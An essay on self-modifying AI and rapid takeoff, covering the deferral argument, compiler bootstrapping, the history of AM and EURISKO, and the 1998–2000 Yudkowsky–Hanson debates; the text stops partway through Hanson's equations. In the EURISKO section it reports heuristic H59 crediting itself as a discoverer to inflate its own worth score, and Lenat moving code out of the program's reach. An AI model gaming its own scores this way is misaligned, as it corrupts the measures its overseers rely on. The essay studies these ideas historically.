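# Self-modifying AI and rapid takeoff: can a system that redesigns itself make up for a slow start?

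## The argument and the terms it uses

Self-modifying AI is software that changes its own code, design or training. Computer scientists have long hoped that such a program could get better at its work, including the work of improving itself. A modest program might then become a very capable one with little further help from people.

That prospect bears on how much effort engineers should put into speed at the outset. Some AI designers have argued for very little. They say the first version can run slowly and waste computing power because the system will later rewrite itself and recover the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made an early form of this deferral argument in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He also coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that starts with modest ability and is designed to understand and rewrite its own code. The community site LessWrong adds to its definition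 that the rewriting happens without human intervention.

### Optimisation and redesign

Optimisation makes an existing design run faster or on less computing power, as when a chess program examines the same positions in half the time. Redesign changes how the system works so that it can do things the old design could not, as when the chess program gains a way to learn from its past games.

The distinction between speed and ability blurs when a program can use extra speed to get better results. A chess program with a fixed time per move can use doubled speed to look further ahead and find moves it used to miss. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, gave IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of a system in which more speed brought a change in quality. In a much simpler self-improving program, he wrote, more speed "just got you the same results faster". The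 value of an optimisation therefore depends on what the program can do with the time it saves.

Economists' models of AI progress often cover optimisation alone. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which AI labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. Forethought calls runaway growth of this sort an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

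### Self-modification and recursive self-improvement

A program can change itself without getting better. Some computer viruses scramble their own code so that antivirus software will not recognise them, but still do exactly what they did before. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), uses them as his example of plain self-modification. He distinguishes them from programs that improve, but only within a fixed method, such as a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions to tune a program's settings. Such programs find the easy gains first, and later gains are rarer and less important.

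Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. For example, an AI might devise a better way of testing changes to its own code, then use it to find changes it would otherwise have missed. More hardware does not qualify by itself. In Yampolskiy's example, a system that buys more of the memory chips it already has gains capacity but is no better at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster kind of memory could count. A usable test from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is "whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced". A chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake fails this test because nothing carries over to the next draft.

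Writers disagree about how much of the work an AI must do for the process to count as recursive self-improvement. Forethought uses the term even where humans still do almost all of the work, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which the company says has not happened yet. Two people who agree on all the facts about a laboratory can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is under way there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the "self" to be a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than one program editing its own files, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. More AI involvement in research is not enough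 to show that this is happening.

### The deferral argument, step by step

1. While people are building the first version, their effort is better spent on getting the design to work than on speed.
2. A working system can improve its own code.
3. Its improvements speed further improvements.
4. The system therefore recovers the early loss, and the slow start has little effect on the final result.

*MURG meets POLITICS* (Samantha Atkins, 2002) quotes and answers a message in which Mike Linksvayer asked, "Who cares if it runs s-l-o-w?" He reasoned that a system that can improve itself soon has abilities far beyond those of humans and merely responds on a different timescale. But he added that a system that runs too slowly might not be stable enough to get going at all, or a later system might overtake it before it reached an interesting level.

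In 2002, developers debated step 1, arguing over whether a self-improving system could tolerate slow code at the start. One critic held that a system needs more resources while it is bootstrapping, so waste at that stage does more harm.

Step 2 is a claim about what programs can do, and people have tested it by building them. The relevant work includes the self-optimising programs of the 1970s and 1980s, later designs that must prove a change useful before making it, and programs that have rewritten their own code since 2023. According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), sceptics use the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that an AI could go on learning and improving itself indefinitely. That belief depends on step 3 as well as step 2, because the improvement would have to continue indefinitely.

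The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson centred on step 3, and researchers have since tried to settle the question with data on how much progress a given amount of research produces. The philosopher David Chalmers made the assumption explicit. Yampolskiy reports that Chalmers argued that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, the series ends in superintelligence, but only if increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation (the "proportionality thesis"). Laboratories that use AI to develop its successors are now testing steps 2 and 3 together.

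Step 4 is a quantitative claim, and it can be false even if the other three steps are true. A slow system has to make its first improvements slowly. How much this delay matters depends on how large the early gains are and whether anyone else is building a faster system meanwhile.

### A compiler that compiles itself

An optimising compiler is the simplest program that improves itself. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a processor runs. An optimising compiler also tries to make the machine code faster without changing what the program does. A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can run it on its own source code.

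Suppose programmers use an old compiler that produces slow machine code to translate the source code of a new, optimising compiler. The result, A, runs slowly because the old compiler produced it, but it produces fast code. They then run A on the same source code and get B, which does the same job as A in less time. The compiler has made a real improvement to itself. When they run B on the source code again, they get C, which is identical to B, because B applied the same rules to the same text as A did, only faster.

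The makers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, rely on this. According to *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's documentation, the standard build compiles GCC three times and can compare the last two results. These should match because the compiler should produce the same output "regardless of how it itself was compiled". If they differ, OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC* explains, the programmers have found a bug.

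A compiler could gain a little from a further pass if it has more possible speed-ups to search through than it has time for, and stops when its time runs out. A faster copy gets through more of the search and finds a few more speed-ups. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and searching 20% more adds a fifth of that gain, or 4% of the original speed. The next pass adds 0.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures shrink in much the same way, from perhaps 20% on the first application to 3% on the second and nothing after a few more.

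The ratio of each gain to the one before it, *k*, determines the outcome. If the first gain is *g* and *k* is below 1, the gains add up to *g*/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | First four gains (% of original speed) | Total in the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20, 4, 0.8, 0.16 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20, 18, 16.2, 14.6 | 200% |
| 1 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | no limit |

An ordinary compiler has a low *k* because its method of finding improvements stays the same. Programmers wrote a list of transformations, and a faster compiler works through the same list. GCC can also be built using measurements of the compiler as it runs, which give the optimiser better information but no new kinds of transformation. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that when a program has a fixed set of improvement rules, the new rules might work faster, "but they can't improve in qualitatively new ways".

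Now suppose that the compiler could invent a transformation. For example, it might find that many programs compute the same value repeatedly, and add a rule to its own list for storing the value instead. The next pass would begin with a rule that the previous pass lacked. If the new rule, or the insight behind it, also helps the compiler to discover further rules, then one improvement has made the next easier to find, and *k* may stay high for many rounds, though it may fall again once the good rules run out. This is redesign, and it requires a far more capable program than optimisation does, since the compiler would have to work out what other programs are doing as well as translate them.

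### One gain or many

In a 2008 post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compared the self-compiling compiler to someone who buys a single bond. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He spends the interest, so his income stays at $100,500 a year, and after fifty years the bond has paid him $25,000. Another investor starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests four fifths of the interest. Her holding grows by 4% a year and reaches about $711,000 after fifty years, because the reinvested interest also earns interest.

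Yudkowsky proposed telling the two cases apart by giving the person a $10,000 windfall and seeing whether their later earnings rise. The same test works on software. An ordinary compiler running on a processor twice as fast will produce the same machine code in half the time. With the same upgrade, a recursively self-improving system would find its next improvement sooner, or find a better one.

Even a loop that passes this test may be a weak one. Modellers often describe its strength with the equation

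dI/dt = c · I^p

where *I* is the system's ability, *c* sets the overall pace and *p*, the feedback exponent, measures how strongly ability speeds its own growth. At *p* = 0 ability has no effect on the pace, and growth is a straight line. At *p* = ½ more ability does bring faster improvement, but each doubling of ability takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. At *p* = 1 every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. At *p* = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do that; something outside the equation would stop it first.

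Taken literally, step 3 of the deferral argument is therefore true for any *p* above zero. But that is not enough to support the expectation of a sudden leap in ability.

### Three meanings of "optimise later"

A designer who plans to optimise later may mean that people will do the optimising. The team writes a clear but slow first version, learns from it, and writes a faster second one by hand. This is common practice in software and mainly takes labour.

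The designer may instead be counting on an ordinary tool, such as an optimising compiler, that turns clear code into fast code. The system being sped up doesn't need to be intelligent, so the tool works as well on a spreadsheet as on an AI. Its gains run out, as a compiler's do.

Alternatively, the designer may expect the system to do the work on itself. Only this plan relies on steps 2 and 3, and only this plan offers both redesign and speed without further work from people. It also requires the system to do the work while it is still slow.

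One project can use all of these, and Atkins (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, thought it should, as long as its members kept them apart. People, and perhaps parts of a self-modifying AI, need clear high-level concepts to work with, while an automated tool can handle the final conversion into efficient machine code. Atkins wrote that mixing up the two jobs "has killed many a project". It can also weaken an argument, because the long success of compilers is good evidence that a tool can recover speed that programmers gave up for clarity, but hardly any evidence that an AI can redesign itself.

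### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more.

Other writers define fast and slow takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days, "slow" if it took decades or centuries, and "moderate" if it fell in between. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares his scheme with several others. Expected timescales have since shortened. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a "slow" view on which the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating scientific research. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by the economy, calling it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

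Christiano defines slow takeoff by how gradually growth speeds up, and some writers now use "slow" to mean "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this usage because a smooth takeoff can take less calendar time than a jumpy one.

The length of a takeoff depends on the system's initial growth rate as well as on the feedback exponent *p*. With *p* = 2, the time until the equation reaches infinity is one divided by the initial growth rate. That is one year if ability starts out growing at 100% a year, and a century if it starts at 1%. Every step of the deferral argument could therefore hold for a system, including feedback strong enough to make its growth accelerate, and its takeoff could still be slow.

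## 1965–1984: the first programs meant to make themselves efficient

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) made the best-known case for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything again. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

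Good's premises support one step of improvement. People designed the first machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, so it can presumably design something better than itself. But an explosion needs many such steps, and Good did not argue that the later ones would be as large or as quick as the first. As with the compiler that compiles itself, the gains could shrink so quickly that their total stays below a fixed limit, even if every machine designs a better one. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers treats Good's passage as the basic argument for an explosion, and his proportionality thesis supplies the missing premise about the size of later gains.

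An earlier essay by Good (1962) comes closer to a claim about returns. He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that the human form took only a million of those years to evolve. He inferred that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then reach a baby Newton or better. He was guessing what people would have to spend to reach the top of the human range. An explosion depends on the cost of going further, and human evolution provides no data on that.

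Good thought people would have to build the first ultraintelligent machine, which would already outperform every human designer, and that such machines would design all the later ones. The deferral argument starts with a much less capable program, which is slow and has to improve itself. Researchers in the 1970s worked on programs like this.

### Quick to write or quick to run

AI programmers wanted to write their first systems quickly, because the systems were short-lived experiments, but they also wanted them to run fast and use little memory. In *Cognitive Economy*, Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) called these aims expressibility and efficiency and said they were torn between the two. A high-level language with general-purpose rules makes a program easy to write and change, but the computer then spends time working out what the rules imply.

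One answer was to write the program twice, as Ray Carhart did when he spent 1977 streamlining part of DENDRAL, a program that works out the structures of chemical compounds, so that it would run on a minicomputer. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University and his two colleagues at the Rand Corporation, a research institute, proposed that programs do this rewriting themselves. A program would record how people were using it, predict what they would ask for next, and change its own code and data to handle those requests with less computation. Existing optimising software mostly analysed a program's text before anyone ran it, whereas Lenat and his colleagues wanted planners, simulators and other AI programs to optimise themselves while they worked. They presented the idea as work in progress and gave examples, but no measurements of how much faster a program became.

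### Monitoring, caching and expectations

One example is a hospital simulator. The original specification favours a design that tracks the order of events but not the time of day. Once the simulator is in use, most questions turn out to be about exact times. A self-monitoring program would detect this and rebuild itself to advance in fixed time steps. Simpler changes could follow rules of thumb, such as compiling any function that runs often and rarely changes.

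If a program monitoring itself recorded every input, function call and decision, the record would take up too much space and take too long to search for patterns. Lenat and colleagues therefore proposed that programmers choose in advance what to record, such as how often each function runs. A program built this way will mostly find the kinds of patterns its programmers expected.

Caching means storing a result in case the program needs it again. For example, a program can deduce that a dog is an animal from the facts that a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. If the question comes up often, storing the answer takes less computation than deducing it each time, even though the stored fact is redundant. Lenat's program EURISKO did the same with mathematical concepts. To list the generalisations of "primes", it climbed a network from primes to numbers, to objects, to "anything", and then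 saved the whole list.

A stored answer can go out of date, so each request in EURISKO carried limits. In one example, the program would reuse the stored list if recomputing it looked likely to take more than 200 milliseconds or 40 cells of memory, or if the list was less than three work cycles old. The list had taken only 54 milliseconds and 6 cells to compute, so EURISKO would reuse it for less than three cycles and then recompute it.

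Expectation-filtering saves effort by skipping checks on things that are almost always true. People entering a room do not look up to confirm that it has a ceiling. A program could likewise assume the usual values and spend its time on inputs that conflict with them. Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that such a program tends to treat unusual data as normal.

### Code that a program can change

Before a program can rewrite part of itself, it has to find that part and determine what the part does. Lenat and colleagues advised programmers to make whatever the program will modify as "separable, clean, and explicit as possible". In a program made of rules, that means storing each rule as a separate module and separating the conditions for using the rule from the rest of its contents.

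This advice strengthens the deferral argument. The slow, expressive version of a program is quick to write and is also the easiest for the program to change. Hand-optimised code may run faster at first but leave the program less able to improve itself.

Compiling has the same drawback. Lenat and colleagues wrote that it reduces "interpretability, interruptibility, and modifiability", and suggested that a program keep both compiled and readable forms. They compared two speech-recognition programs, HARPY and HEARSAY II. HARPY was faster, but any change to its grammar meant recompiling its entire network. HEARSAY II was slower, but its independent modules avoided that delay. If compiling a piece of code takes ten minutes and saves one second per use, it saves time overall only if the program uses the code more than 600 times before the next change. A program may therefore gain least from compiling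 when it is improving itself fastest, because its code is then changing often.

These savings also depend on what Lenat and colleagues called continuity, the assumption that a program's environment does not change "too radically, too rapidly". A rule that would have saved time last month is worth keeping only if next month's work is similar. In the hospital example, the users' questions might keep changing and force one redesign after another. Recursive self-improvement makes the assumption harder to meet, because redesigning itself makes a program's records of its past behaviour less reliable.

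### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat's earlier doctoral program, AM (short for Automated Mathematician, 1976), started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining and judging concepts. It arrived at numbers, arithmetic, primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to find fewer good concepts. The journalist George Johnson (1984) reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that AM started defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought that heuristics written for sets no longer suited the concepts AM was working with. He added some new ones by hand, which helped slightly, and then designed EURISKO to find its own.

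The ambition went beyond heuristics. Greiner (1981), in *Overview of EURISKO*, described a program that would also generate the representations and control procedures it needed for each new field. EURISKO stored every concept as a record with labelled fields, including a "worth" of up to 1,000. Heuristics had the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), gave an example that runs as follows:

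1. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a long record of success, so EURISKO added "generalise H12" to its list of tasks.
2. A further heuristic replaced an AND with an OR in H12's preliminary conditions, so that meeting any one of them was enough.
3. The new version passed the preliminary check much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it.
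4. EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake and tried them out. It kept a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and a variant of a rule against generalising the preliminary check.

The rules EURISKO kept affected how it made later improvements, so this counts as recursive self-improvement, although it only helped EURISKO avoid a mistake.

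EURISKO did worse when it edited its ordinary code. Lenat gave it descriptions of 200 functions from Interlisp, the programming language it ran on. Two of them, EQ and EQUAL, test whether items are the same. EQ is fast and checks for the identical object, while EQUAL also accepts a separate copy with the same contents. EURISKO found that EQ was a stricter version of EQUAL and began to swap one for the other in its own code. A few swaps were improvements, but most were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat had also written the main control loop so that EURISKO could edit it, and he reported that the edits it made there "always resulted in bugs".

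He compared a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable equilibrium, where almost any random change breaks something. EURISKO could usefully modify only those functions that Lenat had divided into small, labelled parts. This supports the 1979 advice to keep modifiable code clean and explicit, and shows how much human preparation the self-modification required.

A program that can edit itself can also corrupt its own scores. In EURISKO, a new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he might add, so he moved a small part of the code out of their reach. Another heuristic called for deleting every heuristic the machine had made. That heuristic happened to be among the first EURISKO deleted, which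 solved the problem.

### The Traveller contests

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a trillion-credit budget. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. The work took 1,300 hours of computing and, according to Johnson, about 10,000 battles.

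Most human players entered about 20 large ships, each with an enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed the whole enemy fleet. EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 US championship, although Lenat had never played the game before.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year EURISKO could not have settled on a winning design in that time. But some of its general heuristics still applied, notably that the best choice for a design feature is usually near, but not at, the extreme. EURISKO produced a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships and won again. The organisers told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped entering.

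The second win is the best evidence from EURISKO for step 3 of the deferral argument, because lessons from one design problem seem to have shortened the work on the next. But it is a single comparison between two similar problems, and Lenat took part in the work. He divided the credit for the win "60/40%" in his own favour. After about every 12 hours of running, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He wrote that EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs, but that neither of them could have won alone.

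The wins also relied on loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to real naval design.

### Why progress stalled

In mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and produced about a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, and Lenat gave no figures on whether the 11 sped up further discoveries. EURISKO did better at designing three-dimensional microchips, as Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons describe in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. It found novel devices, including one that performs two logical operations at once. But the search took about ten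 times as much computing as the fleet designs, and only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

Lenat first attributed AM's decline to its lack of new heuristics. He built EURISKO to learn them, but this proved much harder than he had expected. In 1984, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gave more weight to representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows.

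AM defined each concept with a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. For example, the code for "set of sets" checks that an item is a set and that all its members are sets. Changing "set" to "list" throughout gives "list of lists", also a sensible concept. AM could therefore often produce good mathematics by making small changes to the code, without understanding the mathematics. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same sorts of change mostly produced nonsense. The problem was worse for heuristics from the start, because the code for one could run to more than a page.

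To fix this, Lenat broke each heuristic into many small fields. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, EURISKO began to produce useful heuristics. But the fields had to keep changing, and EURISKO's records gained a new kind of field for about every seven heuristics it found. Lenat had spent about six years working out the earlier ones. Humans did most of the redesign that got the program making progress again, whereas the deferral argument would leave that work to the machine.

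Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT, pointed out in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a discovery program also gets stuck if it cannot use its own discoveries as raw material. With 100 concepts and one way of joining them in pairs, it has at most 10,000 combinations to explore. To go further, it must combine the results. The number of possibilities then grows exponentially with each cycle, so the program also needs good heuristics to choose among them.

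AM's biggest advance, from sets to numbers, did not meet this requirement. A procedure called CANONIZE replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, which made all lists of the same length identical. Lenat saw that the results behaved like numbers and called them numbers. But CANONIZE could recognise only a few fixed kinds of pattern, and the lists it produced had too little structure for it to work on again, so AM used it only once.

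The evidence for these diagnoses is thin. Lenat conceded that his own explanation was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable field from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. EURISKO nevertheless became evidence in the later debate over takeoff.

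### The recovered code

For decades outsiders could not check Lenat's account by running EURISKO, because he kept the source code to himself and later said he had no copy. In late 2023, after his death, a programmer searched for file names that Lenat had given in his thesis. They led to an archive of old Stanford files that held both programs and some Traveller material, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Passwords had protected the files while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revival of the original programming system.

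Researchers could now run EURISKO without Lenat's daily editing and see how much it achieves alone. Neither programmer reports such a test or any new discoveries. The recovered code may differ from the program that won the Traveller tournaments, because the files come from Lenat's Stanford account and the Traveller runs took place on Xerox machines. Even a careful rerun might therefore not reproduce the wins.

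## 1998–2000: the case that a slow self-improving system catches up

In September 1998, Robin Hanson organised a discussion of the singularity, the novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the upheaval he expected once greater-than-human minds existed. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 13 of the 34 people he invited sent comments, and an open debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. One commenter, the philosopher Max More, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that drastically more intelligent machines would follow immediately.

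In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied by explaining how a very inefficient AI could recover from its slow start, and why it might even end up ahead of an efficient one.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe a seed AI. Power is the raw computing available to it. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. Power and efficiency together determine its intelligence, which includes the ability to write better code.

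He treated power as fixed in the short run. It would grow at the computer industry's usual pace until the AI was clever enough to advance hardware technology itself. The other two quantities form a loop, because a more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent on the same computers.

If extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency, the gains die out and the AI has "bottlenecked". If each gain brings another at least as large, the AI has reached what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point. The ratio of each gain to the one before it is the *k* from the example of the self-compiling compiler, except that *k* can now change as the AI improves. An AI might stall for years with a low *k* and then take off after its programmers add an ability or more hardware.

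Yudkowsky expected the main stall to come at redesign, because an AI has to understand its own architecture before it can write new abilities. He cited as a precedent EURISKO, which could not program itself for new domains. He guessed that redesign would be the last serious bottleneck, but attached "no great force" to the guess. He forecast a stall followed by a sharp jump that would start below human level and rapidly pass it.

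Yudkowsky thought the jump would not stop at human level because an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, able to wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. Such an AI might also perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes. It would then be better at programming, the most important skill for self-improvement, than the people who wrote it.

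He also made a case for More's side, which was that humans all have roughly the same intelligence, and this could mean that minds in general get stuck at about that level. Yudkowsky answered that people don't wire their own brains. A much simpler process, laid down by the genes, does that, and any bottleneck would be in that process. If he was right, the human plateau is poor evidence that an AI would stall at the same level, though it doesn't follow that an AI would get past it.

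### A hundred brains' worth of computing

Nobody knew how the brain's wiring process worked, so Yudkowsky thought a first imitation might be very wasteful. He supposed that running a "crude and almost unconscious" seed AI could take a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Twenty years later, such a program might use a tenth of the Internet and still run extremely slowly.

If this AI later became as efficient as the brain, it would need only 1% of its hardware to match its old level of intelligence, leaving 99% free for further thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that by the time the AI had used that capacity, it would probably have found more efficiencies and freed more power, and it might also have learned to build better hardware.

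Yudkowsky contrasted this with a seed AI whose programmers had done better than the brain's wiring process. It might match a human on a tenth of a brain's computing power, but it would have no spare hardware and might be unable to improve on its creators' code. Its intelligence could stay at the human level through two or three doublings of computing power, which would have taken three to four and a half years at the pace he assumed. He expected it to get past that level within ten years.

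The wasteful AI in this comparison has an advantage because it has a thousand times as much hardware as the efficient one, 100 brains' worth against a tenth of one. If the efficient program ran on the same 100 brains' worth, it would use 0.1% of the hardware on its first day and have the rest free, without first having to find a hundredfold saving. If both projects had only one brain's worth, the wasteful program would have a hundredth of the computing it needs, and a hundredfold optimisation would only bring it to human level. The efficient program could have reached that level with nine tenths of the hardware to spare.

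So the example doesn't justify writing wasteful code, but it is a reason to expect a sudden jump if people have already bought a lot of hardware to make up for bad code. One large optimisation would free most of that hardware at once.

The AI also has to find the hundredfold saving. Yudkowsky described what happens "once such a being reaches the Transcend Point", but the hard part comes earlier, when a barely conscious, very slow program must improve itself or people must improve it. He acknowledged that reaching the Transcend Point almost certainly takes some minimum of computing power. A slow AI might get past some obstacles by searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, but extra time might not help if the obstacle lay deep in its architecture.

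### A mind a million times too slow

The subject came up again on the Extropians list in April 2000, when Mike Linksvayer asked why an intelligent program couldn't run slowly on very slow hardware. Another member, Billy Brown, thought a human-level AI would be useless if it ran a million times slower than a person. Yudkowsky replied that it would do "a great deal of good" because it could rewrite its own source code, "however slowly". He added that it could leave most of its work to automatic processes and use conscious thought only briefly.

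His other reasons concerned what people could do once they had the program. They could run it on next year's computers, or use it to persuade IBM or another funder to buy more of this year's. They would know they had solved the problem of intelligence. They could also put a copy on a CD for Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of nanotechnology, to run on the first nanocomputer.

An AI running at a millionth of human speed does about 32 seconds' worth of human thinking a year. If finding a useful change to its code takes the equivalent of an eight-hour working day, the first change would take more than 900 years on fixed hardware. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, the AI would reach human speed after 20 doublings, or 30 years. Even with continuous upgrades, it would have done only about 19 hours of thinking in the first 15 years, so for most of the 30 years its gains would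 come from faster hardware rather than from redesigning itself. Automatic work, such as testing thousands of small changes to the code, is an exception because it could run much faster than the AI's conscious thought.

Yudkowsky had also planned to accept slow code in practice. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a programming language called Flare, that an AI could easily read and modify, and an AI architecture called Aicore. He expected a parallel Flare program on a single processor to be about ten times slower than a serial one, and an AI written in Flare with all the features switched on to "run like molasses". But once Aicore understood Flare programs, it could translate them and its own code into fast machine code. He wrote that the AI would then run as fast as if programmers had written it in C++ or assembly language, which are much closer to what the processor executes.

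This plan relies for speed on a tool that the project would build along the way. The tool doesn't need to start a runaway process, and Yudkowsky did not think it would. He expected it to produce a superbly optimised design, perhaps with some new tricks, but not "a wholly new design with an interesting new purpose". He was also unsure whether the early, slow versions would be fast enough for anyone to use. He planned a worldwide pool in which AIs would share their improvements, but worried that it would collect all the easy improvements in two days and then produce nothing interesting.

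*Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999) describes a program that Perry wrote for his 1984 doctorate. It was meant to improve itself in small steps, and Perry hoped its intelligence would grow exponentially, but it soon ran out of improvements. Yudkowsky blamed the program's fixed rules and the similarity between the part doing the optimising and the part it was optimising. In his own design, the whole AI would work on one specialised module at a time.

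### Big wins or small ones

Hanson began questioning Yudkowsky's forecast as soon as it appeared in 1998. Yudkowsky's reply quoted three lessons that Hanson drew from the long growth of human knowledge and skill. The first was that people try the easy, big improvements first, which offsets the advantage of getting smarter. The second was that whole economies improve together, rather than one creature improving itself. The third was that most growth comes from many small improvements, because big, easy ones are rare.

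Yudkowsky answered that nothing in that history resembles a seed AI. Evolution improved people, so one system was improving another, whereas a seed AI improves itself. He added that AI research had moved in jumps, with a few big successes, including EURISKO, among a great many failures.

*Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) replied that if a handful of big insights were enough, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that was plainly false, small insights that take years to collect must matter a lot. Yudkowsky objected that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand.

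Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Lenat, the author of EURISKO. Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had found most of the big wins. Lenat had gone on to build Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wrong and said that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

Hanson also argued that past breakthroughs had changed growth rates suddenly without suddenly changing levels. The arrival of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, may have made faster growth possible, but their numbers did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Further jumps in growth rates would fit this pattern, but he thought it gave little support to the idea of godlike AIs within weeks.

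Neither side could point to a machine that had successfully and repeatedly redesigned itself. Hanson's cases were real but all involved people, so Yudkowsky could say they did not apply. Yudkowsky said he was relying on a model of his own design, which nobody had built. On 23 September Hanson told him that young people new to AI typically had this sort of confidence in untested designs. Yudkowsky said he knew, and argued that even if his design was wrong, positive feedback "generally turns even a smooth curve steep/flat".

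### Hanson's growth functions

Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, called this a muddled argument. He wrote that positive feedback and people's ability to redesign AI programs had both existed for a long time without any break in the trend. Yudkowsky restated his own view in slightly different terms. Power still meant raw computing. He replaced "efficiency" with "optimisation", meaning the speed and size of the code. Intelligence meant the ability to do interesting things with code or to invent technologies for building things quickly.

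Hanson then translated the claim into mathematics. Let *P*, *O* and *I* stand for power, optimisation and intelligence. If the AI spent all its time on power, *P* would grow at a rate A(*P*, *O*, *I*), and the other two would stay the same. The functions B and C give the rates for optimisation and intelligence in the same way. An AI that divides its time into fractions *a*, *b* and *c* gets

dP/dt = a · A(P, O, I)

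dO/dt = b · B(P, O, I)

dI/dt = c · C(P, O, I)

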